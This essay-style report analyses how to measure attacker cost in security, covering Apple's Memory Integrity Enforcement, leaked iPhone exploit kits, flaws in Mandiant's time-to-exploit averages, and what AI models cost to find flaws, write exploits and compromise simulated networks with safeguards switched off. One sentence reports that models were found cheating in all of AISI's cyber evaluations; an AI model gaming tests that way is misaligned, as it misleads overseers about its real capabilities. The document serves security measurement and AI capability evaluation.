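
Google Threat Intelligence Group also found parts that had moved between kits. Two of Coruna's exploits use the same kernel and hardware flaws as Operation Triangulation. Coruna also contains reusable modules for bypassing particular mitigations, which a developer can combine with newly found flaws. For someone who owns these modules, the next chain costs less than the last, even if it is just as long.

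### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple's latest defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), targets this interchangeability. It was introduced in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. MIE gives each block of memory it protects a secret tag, and the processor allows access only to a program that presents the matching tag. If a program runs past the end of its block, it reaches memory with a different tag, and the phone shuts the program down. The system changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so old references stop working. Earlier software protections could separate only large regions of memory by type, while tags also protect small blocks within a region.

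*Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes five years in which Apple's in-house attack team tested the protection of the same name (MIE), starting with theoretical attacks and simulations and ending on prototype hardware. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spies had used against Apple's products, and Apple presents results for six. MIE stopped each of the six at several steps, and replacing the broken parts with new flaws did not restore any of them. Because attackers adapt, the team also examined newer flaws that it thought most likely to survive MIE. A few did, including overflows that stay inside a single block of memory, but the team found them too unreliable to build on.

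If these results hold, MIE raises attacker cost by making usable flaws rarer at most layers at once, without lengthening the chain. In the earlier example, halving *p* from 50% to 25% at four of the five layers makes a full chain sixteen times less likely, but the chain length stays at five, so an analyst who tracked only that number would miss the improvement.

Apple's testers knew the design better than any outsider could, so their failure is stronger evidence that it is secure, but they also worked for the company selling the phone. Apple reports "substantial effort" but no hours, so the result shows only that success would have taken them more than some unknown amount of effort.

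The first public success against MIE came eight months later. The security firm Calif used two flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to control of the kernel on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, which has the same protection. Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April 2026, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit, though Calif says getting past MIE needed human expertise.

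This is strong evidence that MIE does not make kernel memory attacks prohibitively expensive. That step requires at most a week's work by a small expert team. But the attackers started with a program already running on the Mac, so they defeated only the last layer. An attack on an iPhone through Safari would also have to get through the browser, pointer authentication and the sandboxes, several of which MIE also protects. *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), a collection of reactions, quotes a later analysis by ironPeak that still called MIE "a real improvement".

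Spies were still finding ways into Apple's devices a year after the launch. Kovacs (2026), in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to ‘Extremely Sophisticated Attack’*, reports that Apple fixed a flaw in its graphics software in September after Meta warned of it. The attack counts against MIE only if it worked on a device with the new chips, since older iPhones lack the hardware MIE needs. Nobody entered the iPhone category at Pwn2Own in October, which is weak evidence in MIE's favor. So far nobody has published a full exploit chain from a web page or message to the kernel of an iPhone with MIE.

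Apple also said in its announcement that there had "never been a successful, widespread malware attack against iPhone". It said the only system-level attacks it saw came from spyware firms, which spend millions of dollars to reach a very small number of people, but this was out of date within months.

### What a long chain costs its next owner

Google first saw DarkSword in November 2025, on a fake Snapchat website aimed at people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month, an operation linked to the Turkish spyware vendor PARS Defense used it in Turkey, and in January another PARS customer used it in Malaysia. From December, a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks other vendors and groups probably had it too.

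Some of these users don't seem to have understood the exploits they had. The group behind the Snapchat site ran a version that sent every phone the exploit for iOS 18.7, whichever iOS release the phone was running, though the group may have received an early copy with mistakes in it. The Russian group left a comment in its code suggesting that it didn't know whether one of the steps was still necessary. It could still use a chain of five flaws that it would probably have struggled to build.

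Coruna had already passed through a similar series of users. A spyware vendor's customer used it in February 2025, the same Russian group used it that summer, and by the end of the year a criminal group in China was using it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how the kit passed between them but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

After both kits leaked, criminals used them on a much larger scale. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online advertisements leading to pages that attack iPhones. Loading the page is enough to infect a vulnerable phone, and the malware then looks for the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Between May and November 2026, the researchers linked more than 480 domains to the operation, with targets in over 47 countries. A selector checks each visitor's iOS version and chooses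 among four kits, including Coruna and DarkSword. The operators generate a separate copy of the malware for each advertising channel to see which channel brought in each stolen wallet.

Antipov reports that these criminals had modified the kits, as code from an exposed server showed, and had prepared for phones already patched against DarkSword, but the researchers found no working exploit for iOS 26. *P7 DarkSword*, a variant that the security firm iVerify found on a bank employee's iPhone in August, also uses no new flaws. Schwarzenbach (2026) explains in *Gefahr für iPhones* that the variant's developers had improved only the malware that runs after a successful break-in. In both cases, people worked on making money from access that someone else had paid to develop.

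In the earlier example, a sixth layer raised the developer's cost from $1 million to $1.2 million. Someone who downloads a leaked kit pays neither amount. They pay for advertisements, domains and small changes to the code, which cost the same whether the chain uses two flaws or six, and spreading that cost over many victims lowers the cost of each theft.

The researchers gave no figures for infections or thefts, so the number of people who lost money is unknown. But the attempts were widespread. In a separate attack on 16 November, criminals hijacked scripts on the websites of 178 organisations and served the same two kits to iPhones. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) cites a security report in which criminal attacks account for most detections of iPhone spyware.

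None of this tests MIE, since every iPhone that has it shipped with iOS 26, and the original Coruna and DarkSword work only on earlier versions. The kits are useful to their second and third owners only while people keep running old software. Apple had fixed all six DarkSword flaws by iOS 26.3, more than half a year before the worst of the thefts. WhatsApp announced on 30 November that it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026). Each person who updates leaves the owner of an old exploit chain with one fewer potential victim, although the requirement adds no layer of defence to the phone and doesn't change the cost of a new chain.

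## Mandiant's time-to-exploit figures

Someone with a leaked iPhone kit can attack only people who haven't installed the fix, so it matters how long those people have before attacks begin. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative average means that attacks began, on average, before a fix was available.

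The average depends partly on which flaws Mandiant includes, how long it has watched them and how many of them are zero-days. The figures therefore don't show that work which once took attackers two months now takes no time.

### What went into each average

Mandiant published the series in pieces. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) describes the company's sample for 2018–19. Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* quotes a 2023 Mandiant analysis for the averages up to 2022. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a notice on a Google forum by matthewnichols (2024), gives the sample for 2023, and SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives that year's average.

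| Period | Average | Flaws in the sample | Zero-days among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% | Duo; Metrick and colleagues |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | 61% | Duo |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% | Duo |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% | SC Media; matthewnichols |
| 2024 | −1 day | – | – | Mandiant |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – | Mandiant |

M-Trends gives the last two averages in a single sentence, with no sample size or rule for outliers beside them.

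The early and the negative figures both measure the time from the fix to the first known attack, and both include zero-days. Zero-days already counted as negative numbers in the 2021–22 figures, as Mandiant's treatment of unfixed flaws shows. Seven of those 246 flaws still had no fix, so Mandiant counted the wait for each only up to the end of that flaw's year. Without that cap, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32. The 12-day difference across 246 flaws comes to about 2,950 days, or roughly 420 for each of the seven. A longer wait for a fix can lower the average only if the time before the fix counts as negative.

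The choice of flaws did change. The samples for 2021–22 and 2023 contain only flaws disclosed in those years. The first sample contains flaws that attackers exploited, or that received a catalogue number, between January 2018 and September 2019, so it includes old flaws first attacked in that period. Metrick and colleagues mention two, with catalogue numbers from 2010 and 2012, that were first attacked in 2019.

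Those two flaws could account for the entire 63 days. Sixty flaws with an average of 63 days add up to 3,780 days. If the maker fixed the first flaw in 2010, that flaw contributes at least eight years, or about 2,920 days, and the average for the other 59 is at most 15 days. Removing the second flaw as well makes the average negative if its fix was at least two and a half years old when the attack came.

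This calculation assumes that Mandiant derived the 63 days from exactly these 60 flaws, which Metrick and colleagues don't confirm. If it did, the average for newly disclosed flaws alone might already have fallen below zero in 2018–19, about five years before Mandiant's published figure did.

### The mix effect

The average also combines flaws exploited after a fix is released with flaws exploited before it. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, six of them 10 days after the fix and four 20 days before it. The average is (6 × 10 − 4 × 20) / 10, or −2 days. If one flaw moves from the first group to the second, the average falls to (5 × 10 − 5 × 20) / 10, or −5 days, even though no attacker has become faster at exploiting a flaw after its fix.

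Something like this happened in 2023, when the share of zero-days rose from 62% to 70%. These reports don't include Mandiant's separate averages for zero-days and N-days, but a rough reconstruction shows how much the shift could matter. If attacks on the 93 N-days of 2021–22 came an average of 140 days after the fix, and attacks on the 153 zero-days an average of 34 days before it, the combined average would be the published 32 days. With the same two group averages, the 41 N-days and 97 zero-days of 2023 would give 18 days. On these assumptions, the change in mix alone explains about half of the fall from 32 days to 5.

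A larger share of zero-days is bad in itself, because customers have no fix to install. But a plain percentage shows the change more clearly, and it can fall as well as rise. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) found that zero-days made up 52% of widespread threats in 2021 and 53% through early 2024, with a dip in between.

Averaging zero-days and N-days together also misleads readers. An SC Media headline says that attackers exploit zero-days within five days, but a zero-day attack by definition comes before the fix. The five-day figure is an average over both groups and may describe very few actual flaws. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) mistakenly takes a negative average to mean that attackers exploit the median flaw before its fix. Zero-days were a majority in all four samples up to 2023, so attackers exploited the median flaw before its fix even in 2018–19, when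 the average was 63 days.

### Have attackers become faster after a fix?

N-days alone are a better test of attackers' speed, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was and both sides can start work on the same day. In Mandiant's 2018–19 sample, attackers exploited 27% of all flaws within a month after the fix. That is about 64% of the N-days, which made up 42% of the sample. The share of N-days exploited within a month was 31% (29 of 93) in 2021–22 and, according to CPO Magazine, 56% in 2023.

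Attackers seem to have been slower in 2021–22 than in 2018–19, and by 2023 they had roughly returned to their earlier pace, so these figures don't show a steady acceleration. The share of N-days attacked within a week was about 29% in both 2018–19 and 2023. The samples are small, with only about 25 N-days for 2018–19 and 41 for 2023, so a modest change in speed could easily go undetected, but a fall on the scale of 63 days to 5 should be visible.

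In the passage Duo quotes, Mandiant's researchers say that the time to exploit N-days "may have grown slightly" in 2021–22, even though the overall average fell from 44 days to 32. The share of zero-days barely changed between the two periods, so the average probably fell because zero-day attacks started longer before the fix, or because of a few extreme values.

Some attackers were already very fast at the start of the series. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws from 2018–19 that attackers appeared to exploit within two days after someone published exploit code. They also found two flaws that attackers exploited within hours of the fix's release. Administrators in 2019 could therefore have had far less time to install a fix than the 63-day average.

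### Short follow-up, better detection and new targets

Attackers have had less time to exploit recent flaws. At least a quarter of the N-days in Mandiant's earlier samples were first attacked more than six months after disclosure, CPO Magazine reports, compared with two of the 41 from 2023. Attackers may have lost interest in older flaws, but they could still attack more of the 2023 flaws for the first time years from now.

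The problem is worse for 2025. M-Trends covers investigations up to 31 December of that year. If the average has the same cutoff, a flaw fixed on 1 December can add at most 30 days to the total, while a zero-day can subtract months or years. If someone first attacked that December flaw two years after its fix, including it in a sample as large as the one for 2023 would raise the average by about five days, undoing most of the fall from −1 to −7.

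Late discoveries can also lower the average. Google first counted 97 zero-days for 2023 (Stone and Sadowski, 2024, *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*). A year later the count was 98 (ThaiCERT, 2025, *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024*), and Google Threat Intelligence Group has since raised it to 100. The estimate of −7 days could therefore move in either direction as investigators learn more about 2025.

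Investigators have also become better at spotting zero-day attacks. TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says* reports that Mandiant gives this as one reason for the higher numbers, since more attacks probably went unnoticed in earlier years. Suppose attackers start using a flaw 30 days before its fix, but the earliest known attack came 20 days after the fix. The flaw enters the average as +20. If better records later reveal the first attack, the figure changes to −30, a difference of 50 days even though the attackers did nothing differently.

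Attackers have changed their targets too. Most of the flaws in the 2018–19 sample were in Microsoft products. By 2021–22, companies other than Microsoft, Google and Apple accounted for more than half of the exploited flaws for the first time, according to Onapsis' *More Aggressive Time-to-Exploit Vulnerability Trends Affect Oracle and SAP Security Too*. Products for businesses made up 37% of zero-days in 2023, 44% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, according to ThaiCERT and Google Threat Intelligence Group. Many of these products are firewalls, remote-access gateways and other network equipment, which often can't run the security software that would reveal an intruder.

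Brokers' prices suggest that such equipment is easier to break into than an iPhone, so attackers who switch from phones to firewalls are probably choosing easier targets. That switch could lower the average time-to-exploit even if phones and firewalls stayed as secure as before. AI may also be making attackers faster, though Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

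### A third of exploited flaws is not a third of all flaws

These averages include only flaws that attackers have exploited, which were barely 1% of all the flaws disclosed in 2025. The security firm VulnCheck counted 884 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited that year. Attackers had exploited nearly a third of them on or before the day of public disclosure, up from about a quarter in 2024.

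Writers often drop the word "exploited" when they repeat such figures. AlgeriaTech, for example, states that attackers exploit 28.3% of "all disclosed CVEs" (publicly catalogued flaws) within 24 hours of disclosure. By VulnCheck's figures, attackers exploit about 100 of every 10,000 disclosed flaws, and perhaps 30 of those by the day of disclosure, which is 0.3% of the total. The true share for 2025 may be somewhat higher, because the 884 may include older flaws, but it can't be much above 1%, since attackers exploit only about 1% of disclosed flaws at all.

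The mistake matters to anyone deciding what to fix first. An administrator who believed that attackers would exploit more than a quarter of new flaws within a day would have to treat every update as an emergency. Given the correct figure, it makes sense to find the few flaws that attackers are using and fix those immediately.

xm4ch1ne's chart has a similar problem. It plots Mandiant's averages against figures from the security company Edgescan, which show that organisations take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws in their web applications. The lines cross around 2020, which xm4ch1ne describes as the start of an "attacker advantage". But Mandiant's line covers only flaws that attackers used, while Edgescan's covers serious flaws in general, most of which nobody attacks. The crossing therefore doesn't mean that attackers usually arrive before organisations have repaired a flaw.

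### Other clocks with the same name

Several organisations publish a "time-to-exploit" that measures something different from Mandiant's. Google Cloud's *AI Threat Defense* gives an average of 1.6 days, while Mandiant, which belongs to the same company, gives −7. The 1.6-day figure comes from the website Zero Day Clock, which counts from when the US National Vulnerability Database publishes a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found that this database listed flaws from 2024 and 2025 an average of 15.2 days after their first disclosure. Counting from the database entry instead of the first disclosure would make attackers look about two weeks faster.

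The choice between a median and a mean matters as much. Rapid7 (2023) studied 50 notable flaws from 2022 and reported a median of one day from disclosure to exploitation. Mandiant's mean for 2021–22 was 32 days. The firms used different samples and starting events, but even in a single sample, a few very late attacks can raise the mean by weeks while barely changing the median.

TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports another series, in which the average fell from 745 days to 44 over about six years. A chart that started with that 745 and ended with Mandiant's −7 would show an even larger drop than Mandiant's own figures do, much as joining two brokers' price lists exaggerates the rise in iPhone exploit prices.

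### What hardening does to the average

For an N-day, time-to-exploit measures how long attackers take to study a fix, build an exploit and decide to use it. For a zero-day, it measures how long attackers had been using the flaw before the maker released a fix, which depends largely on how soon someone noticed the attacks and how quickly the maker responded. If makers in the ten-flaw example fixed the zero-days 5 days after the first attack instead of 20, the average would rise from −2 days to +4, though the products would be no harder to attack.

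Hardening a product can raise or lower the average. Suppose a new mitigation makes each of the six N-days take 30 days to exploit instead of 10. The average rises from −2 days to +10, as a defender would hope. Now suppose the mitigation instead makes two of the six impossible to exploit, while the other four still take 10 days. Those two drop out of the sample, and the average falls to (4 × 10 − 4 × 20) / 8, or −5 days. The average fell by the same amount in the earlier example, where attackers had gained a zero-day, but this time customers are safer.

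Time-to-exploit doesn't account for how quickly customers install fixes, which determines how many of them an N-day attack can reach. It also measures only the time to the first attack, even when most of the attackers come later. Mandiant reports that at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP issued a fix in April 2025. Six more groups exploited it afterwards. The flaw counts as a zero-day with a negative time-to-exploit, but a company that installed the fix on the day of its release would have been safe from any attack those six groups began after that.

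Zero-day counts by product are a better measure of hardening, because they at least separate phones from firewalls. Between 2023 and 2024, known zero-days fell from 17 to 11 in browsers and from 17 to 9 in mobile devices, according to SOCRadar's *Google's 2024 Zero-Day Report* (2025). Google attributed the declines to makers' investment in mitigations and secure development, Cybersecurity Dive reports. But the mobile count rose to 15 in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

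These counts can rise without phones becoming weaker. When investigators catch one long exploit chain, they can add several zero-days to the total, so a defence that forces attackers to use longer chains may increase the count. The count can also fall because attackers have become better at hiding. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) warned that a 40% fall in 2022 was not a clear win for security.

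### Survival curves for a fixed group of flaws

A better statistic would start with all the flaws that vendors fixed in a given period, such as the first quarter of 2025, whether or not anyone had attacked them. The analyst would exclude the zero-days and record what share of the rest was still unattacked after 7, 30, 90 and 365 days, which gives a survival curve. The analyst could compare flaws from 2025 with flaws from 2020 at the same age, so the older group's extra years of follow-up would not distort the result.

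The method can also use flaws too new for a full year of follow-up. Let *n* be the number of flaws still unattacked and under observation at the start of a period, and *d* the number that attackers hit for the first time during it. The share that remains unattacked through the period is 1 − *d*/*n*, and the analyst multiplies these shares across periods to estimate the share still unattacked at the end.

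For example, suppose attackers hit 10 of 1,000 flaws in the first week. Another 200 of them are only a week old, so the second-week calculation excludes them. If attackers hit 8 of the remaining 790 in that week, the share still unattacked after two weeks is 0.99 × (1 − 8/790), or 98.0%. Counting 18 attacks among 1,000 flaws would give 98.2%, because it assumes that attackers will hit none of the 200 new flaws in their second week.

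Zero-days need separate figures for their number, their share of exploited flaws, and the days between the first known attack and the fix. Duo gives some of this for 2021–22, when makers fixed 101 of the 153 zero-days within a week of the first known attack. Separate curves for phones, browsers and network equipment would keep a shift in attackers' targets from being mistaken for a change in how quickly they exploit flaws. Better detection would still affect all of these figures, because they include only attacks that someone noticed.

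Zero Day Clock comes closest to this among the series that run into 2026. It publishes its method and flags zero-days, but it covers only flaws with a known exploit and doesn't follow a fixed group of flaws over time. It also replaces negative times with zero before calculating a median, which hides how long zero-day attacks went on before disclosure. Its forecasts use an exponential decline fitted to data from 2018 onward. The data for the most recent years doesn't yet include late attacks, so the fitted curve will tend to fall too steeply.

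Even a good survival curve would reflect both how difficult an attack is and how interested attackers are in making it. Only a record of the hours developers spend turning a newly released fix into a working exploit would separate the two.

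## The cost of attacks carried out by AI models

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in April 2026, reports what it cost to run the company's new AI model, in place of human developers, to search widely used software for flaws and write exploits for them. AI companies charge for a model by the amount of text it reads and writes, so every attempt has a price, whether it succeeds or fails.

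The year also provides a natural test of attacker cost as a measure of security progress. Attackers' tools improved sharply within months while much of the software stayed the same, so the fall in the cost of attacking that software was not caused by anything the defenders did.

### Anthropic's bills for Mythos Preview

| Target | Work | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 1,000 runs | a flaw that lets outsiders crash a machine, and several dozen other findings | under $20,000 |
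| FFmpeg, a video library | several hundred runs | several important flaws | about $10,000 |
| Linux, starting from a known flaw | half a day | an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control | under $1,000 |
| Linux, chaining two known flaws | under a day | the same | under $2,000 |

The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. That figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", Carlini and colleagues write, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. A run cost about $20 on average and one in a thousand found the flaw, so Schechter's formula gives a fairer estimate, an expected cost of about $20,000.

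The cost per finding is much lower if any flaw counts. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, take "several dozen" findings to mean 24 to 48, which gives $417 to $833 each. But the crash was the most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD, so none of these findings was a cheap way to take over a machine.

The two Linux cost figures cover only successful exploits. Anthropic gave the model 100 publicly known flaws. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those worked. Carlini and colleagues then chose two exploits to describe. If failures cost as much as successes, the average cost per working exploit would be up to twice as high. Both exploits also need a permission that most hardened machines disable.

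The model found Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. If each scan cost about as much as an OpenBSD run, 3,000 scans would have cost $60,000. Because the model had not produced a working exploit, the result is censored, and this figure is a rough lower bound on the cost of a remote Linux exploit for this model in April 2026.

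### Staff, checking and access

All these figures are charges for running the model. They exclude pay for the staff who built the scaffold (the software that starts each run, assigns it a file to examine and collects the results) and for the small team that worked on the project for several weeks. Three people each paid $250,000 a year would cost $62,500 for a month, about twice the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bills combined. Spread over a thousand flaws, that adds about $60 to each, so the omission matters a great deal for a first attack but very little for a long campaign.

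Checking the results also costs money. Pesoli and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier project in which Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, examined the Firefox browser. Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 described real bugs, but Mozilla classed only 22 as security vulnerabilities. If an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report and costs $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities.

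A defender has to establish whether a report is correct, how serious the flaw is and whether a fix will break something else. An attacker can skip most of this work and run the exploit to see if it works. Adding the defender's checking costs to the cost of running the model would therefore overstate what an attacker pays. But an attacker also has expenses that Anthropic didn't, such as making the exploit reliable on other people's machines and avoiding detection.

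The largest omission from the April cost figures was access to the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so a criminal could not buy a $20 run. Such restrictions lose their effect as other models catch up. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that its finding could not be used to predict whether open models would match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview.

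The dollar figures don't reflect the fall in the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues also report that the model took hours to write exploits that expert testers estimated would have taken them weeks, though Anthropic did not time the testers on the same task.

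### The same Firefox, a newer model

Anthropic's best evidence on cost comes from a test in which it gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 and counted how often each produced a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Pesoli and colleagues put the total cost of the Opus 4.6 attempts at about $4,000, or $2,000 per exploit.

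Anthropic gives no total cost for the second test. If it was also $4,000, each exploit cost about $22. If the newer model was five times as expensive to run, each cost about $110. Either way, the cost per exploit fell by at least 94% between two models whose results Anthropic published about a month apart. Both tests used the same browser version.

These exploits would not have worked against an ordinary Firefox user, because Anthropic tested the engine without the browser's sandbox and other defences. Mozilla had also fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. But both models had the same advantages, so the size of the fall in price is more reliable than either price.

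Costs don't fall equally for every target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares two OpenAI models on the same challenges, which involve finding new flaws in real systems. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. If an attempt cost the same with each model, the cost per success fell by 78%, 50% and 56% respectively. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "elite" category, so the cost there remained unknown.

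Carlini and colleagues suggest that many mitigations make an attack tedious but not impossible, and that a model can do tedious work quickly and cheaply. They expect these mitigations to weaken considerably, while defences that impose a hard barrier should keep their value. If they are right, a mitigation that added three weeks to a human developer's work would have looked excellent in a 2025 test but might add only a few dollars to the cost of a model's attack. The $21,000 that Google offered for defeating its experimental Linux mitigations is a weak measure for the same reason, because Google set the amount in 2022 for people.

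### The Institute's simulated networks

An exploit is only one part of a break-in. To test whether a model can carry out the rest, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model attacks on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

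A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Taken at face value, this halves the expected number of attempts per success, from 3.3 to 1.7. But with so few attempts, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the range's designers reviewed it for weaknesses and did not deliberately add a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised the network, but on 1 December 2026 AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both Astra models, made by OpenAI, had done so in every completed run without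 human help.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

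The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it was reliable under these conditions. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. Counting failed runs would therefore add little to the $168, but it would add more than a little to the $50 for the OpenBSD flaw.

The test conditions matter more. AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, so the $168 excludes whatever an outsider would spend on a jailbreak. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

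A rough example shows how much the absence of defenders could matter. Suppose an intruder pays $1,000 for an initial foothold in each company and then $168 to run the model, and defenders stop nine of every ten attempts. Each successful break-in then costs ten times $1,168, or $11,680, of which the model accounts for $1,680. If the model were free, the cost would still be $10,000. When the model is this cheap to run, most of the cost comes from gaining initial access and from attempts that defenders stop, and Zero Energy did not test either.

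GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is another censored result, because the older model might have succeeded with a larger budget. AISI found in separate work that raising the compute limit changes which tasks a model can complete. Flaws in a test can instead make a model look more capable than it is. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which means a model can sometimes pass without showing the skill being tested.

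### Attacker cost has a date

The Firefox and Zero Energy results show that attacker cost depends on both the defence and the attackers that exist at the time. A company network as strong as Zero Energy would have kept out GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, even if the company had left every setting unchanged.

The same was true of RSA, but its factoring record stood for more than six years. AI models are improving faster. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, task length grows eightfold in 14 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already ahead of that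 trend. Task length isn't cost, but a defence that relies on an attack taking a long time will lose much of its protection in that time.

A published attacker cost should state the test date, the model used, its computing budget and whether its safeguards were on. A buyer comparing two products would need costs measured with the same model, because a product tested in March will usually look stronger than an equally good one tested the following December.

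With models, testers could also repeat a test with the same attacker years later, which no earlier measure allowed because human attackers learn, change jobs and respond to better offers. Anthropic or AISI could keep an old model unchanged and run it with the same scaffold and budget against each new version of a product. A rise in cost could not then be explained by a change in the attacker's tools.

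Firefox would be a good first subject because Mozilla reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs identified by Mythos Preview, 180 of them high-severity. Running the April version of the model on Firefox 147 and Firefox 150 would show whether removing that many flaws had made the next one more expensive to find. Rescorla raised the same doubt about repairs in general, and this test could help settle it for one product. The result would apply only to that model, and testers would have to exclude flaws it had seen before. In a few of Anthropic's Linux tests, Mythos Preview referred to published exploit guides.

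### Do cheaper discoveries help defenders?

Pesoli and colleagues use "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They argue that AI models shift the constraint from finding flaws to fixing them. When searching is cheap, software makers receive many more reports, and progress is limited by how many flaws defenders can reproduce, assess for severity, fix and release patches for in a given time.

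A well-staffed software maker can increase the number of bugs it fixes. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, using an automated system that generated tests, removed duplicates and tracked fixes. Many open-source projects, by contrast, depend on volunteers who review reports in the evenings and at weekends. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them on.

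Vlcek disagrees that discovery is becoming a commodity. His company, AISLE, sells AI tools that find flaws, so it benefits if customers believe that good discovery is rare. He argues that everyone who puts a simple request to the same public model gets much the same results. Exploit buyers pay for exclusivity, which those results lack. Flaws that only one party can find keep their price, and each better model exposes a new set of difficult ones. He adds that different tools examining the same code produce lists of flaws that barely overlap, though this comes from AISLE's own comparisons.

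Pesoli and colleagues partly agree. They expect unverified reports to become cheap while reliable exploit chains remain expensive. A chain has to work on real phones without alerting anyone, and finding one flaw, even at low cost, is only a small part of that work.

The more important disagreement is about what happens to easily found flaws. Vlcek thinks defenders deal with such flaws everywhere within days, which makes them worthless. If repair is the bottleneck, as Pesoli and colleagues argue, many will stay open for months. A broker would pay nothing for a flaw that thousands of people know about, but the flaw would still let a criminal into any system whose maker or owner hadn't fixed it. Broker prices could then stay high while the cost of attacking ordinary companies collapsed.

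The repair figures support Pesoli and colleagues on this point, at least for software without a large security team. But cheaper exploits need not lead to an equal rise in break-ins, because an attacker who can buy a password for a few dollars has little use for even a cheap exploit. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that attackers exploited a flaw to get into 20% of breached organisations and misused login details in 22%.

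### Broker prices in 2026

Exploit brokers have not visibly changed their prices in response to the new models. Crowdfense's top offers for phone exploits, as ForkLog reported them in May 2026, were the same as in 2024. That fits Vlcek's view that the best exploits remain scarce, but it is weak evidence because Mythos Preview was only about a month old in May, few people had access to it, and brokers can leave their price lists unchanged for years.

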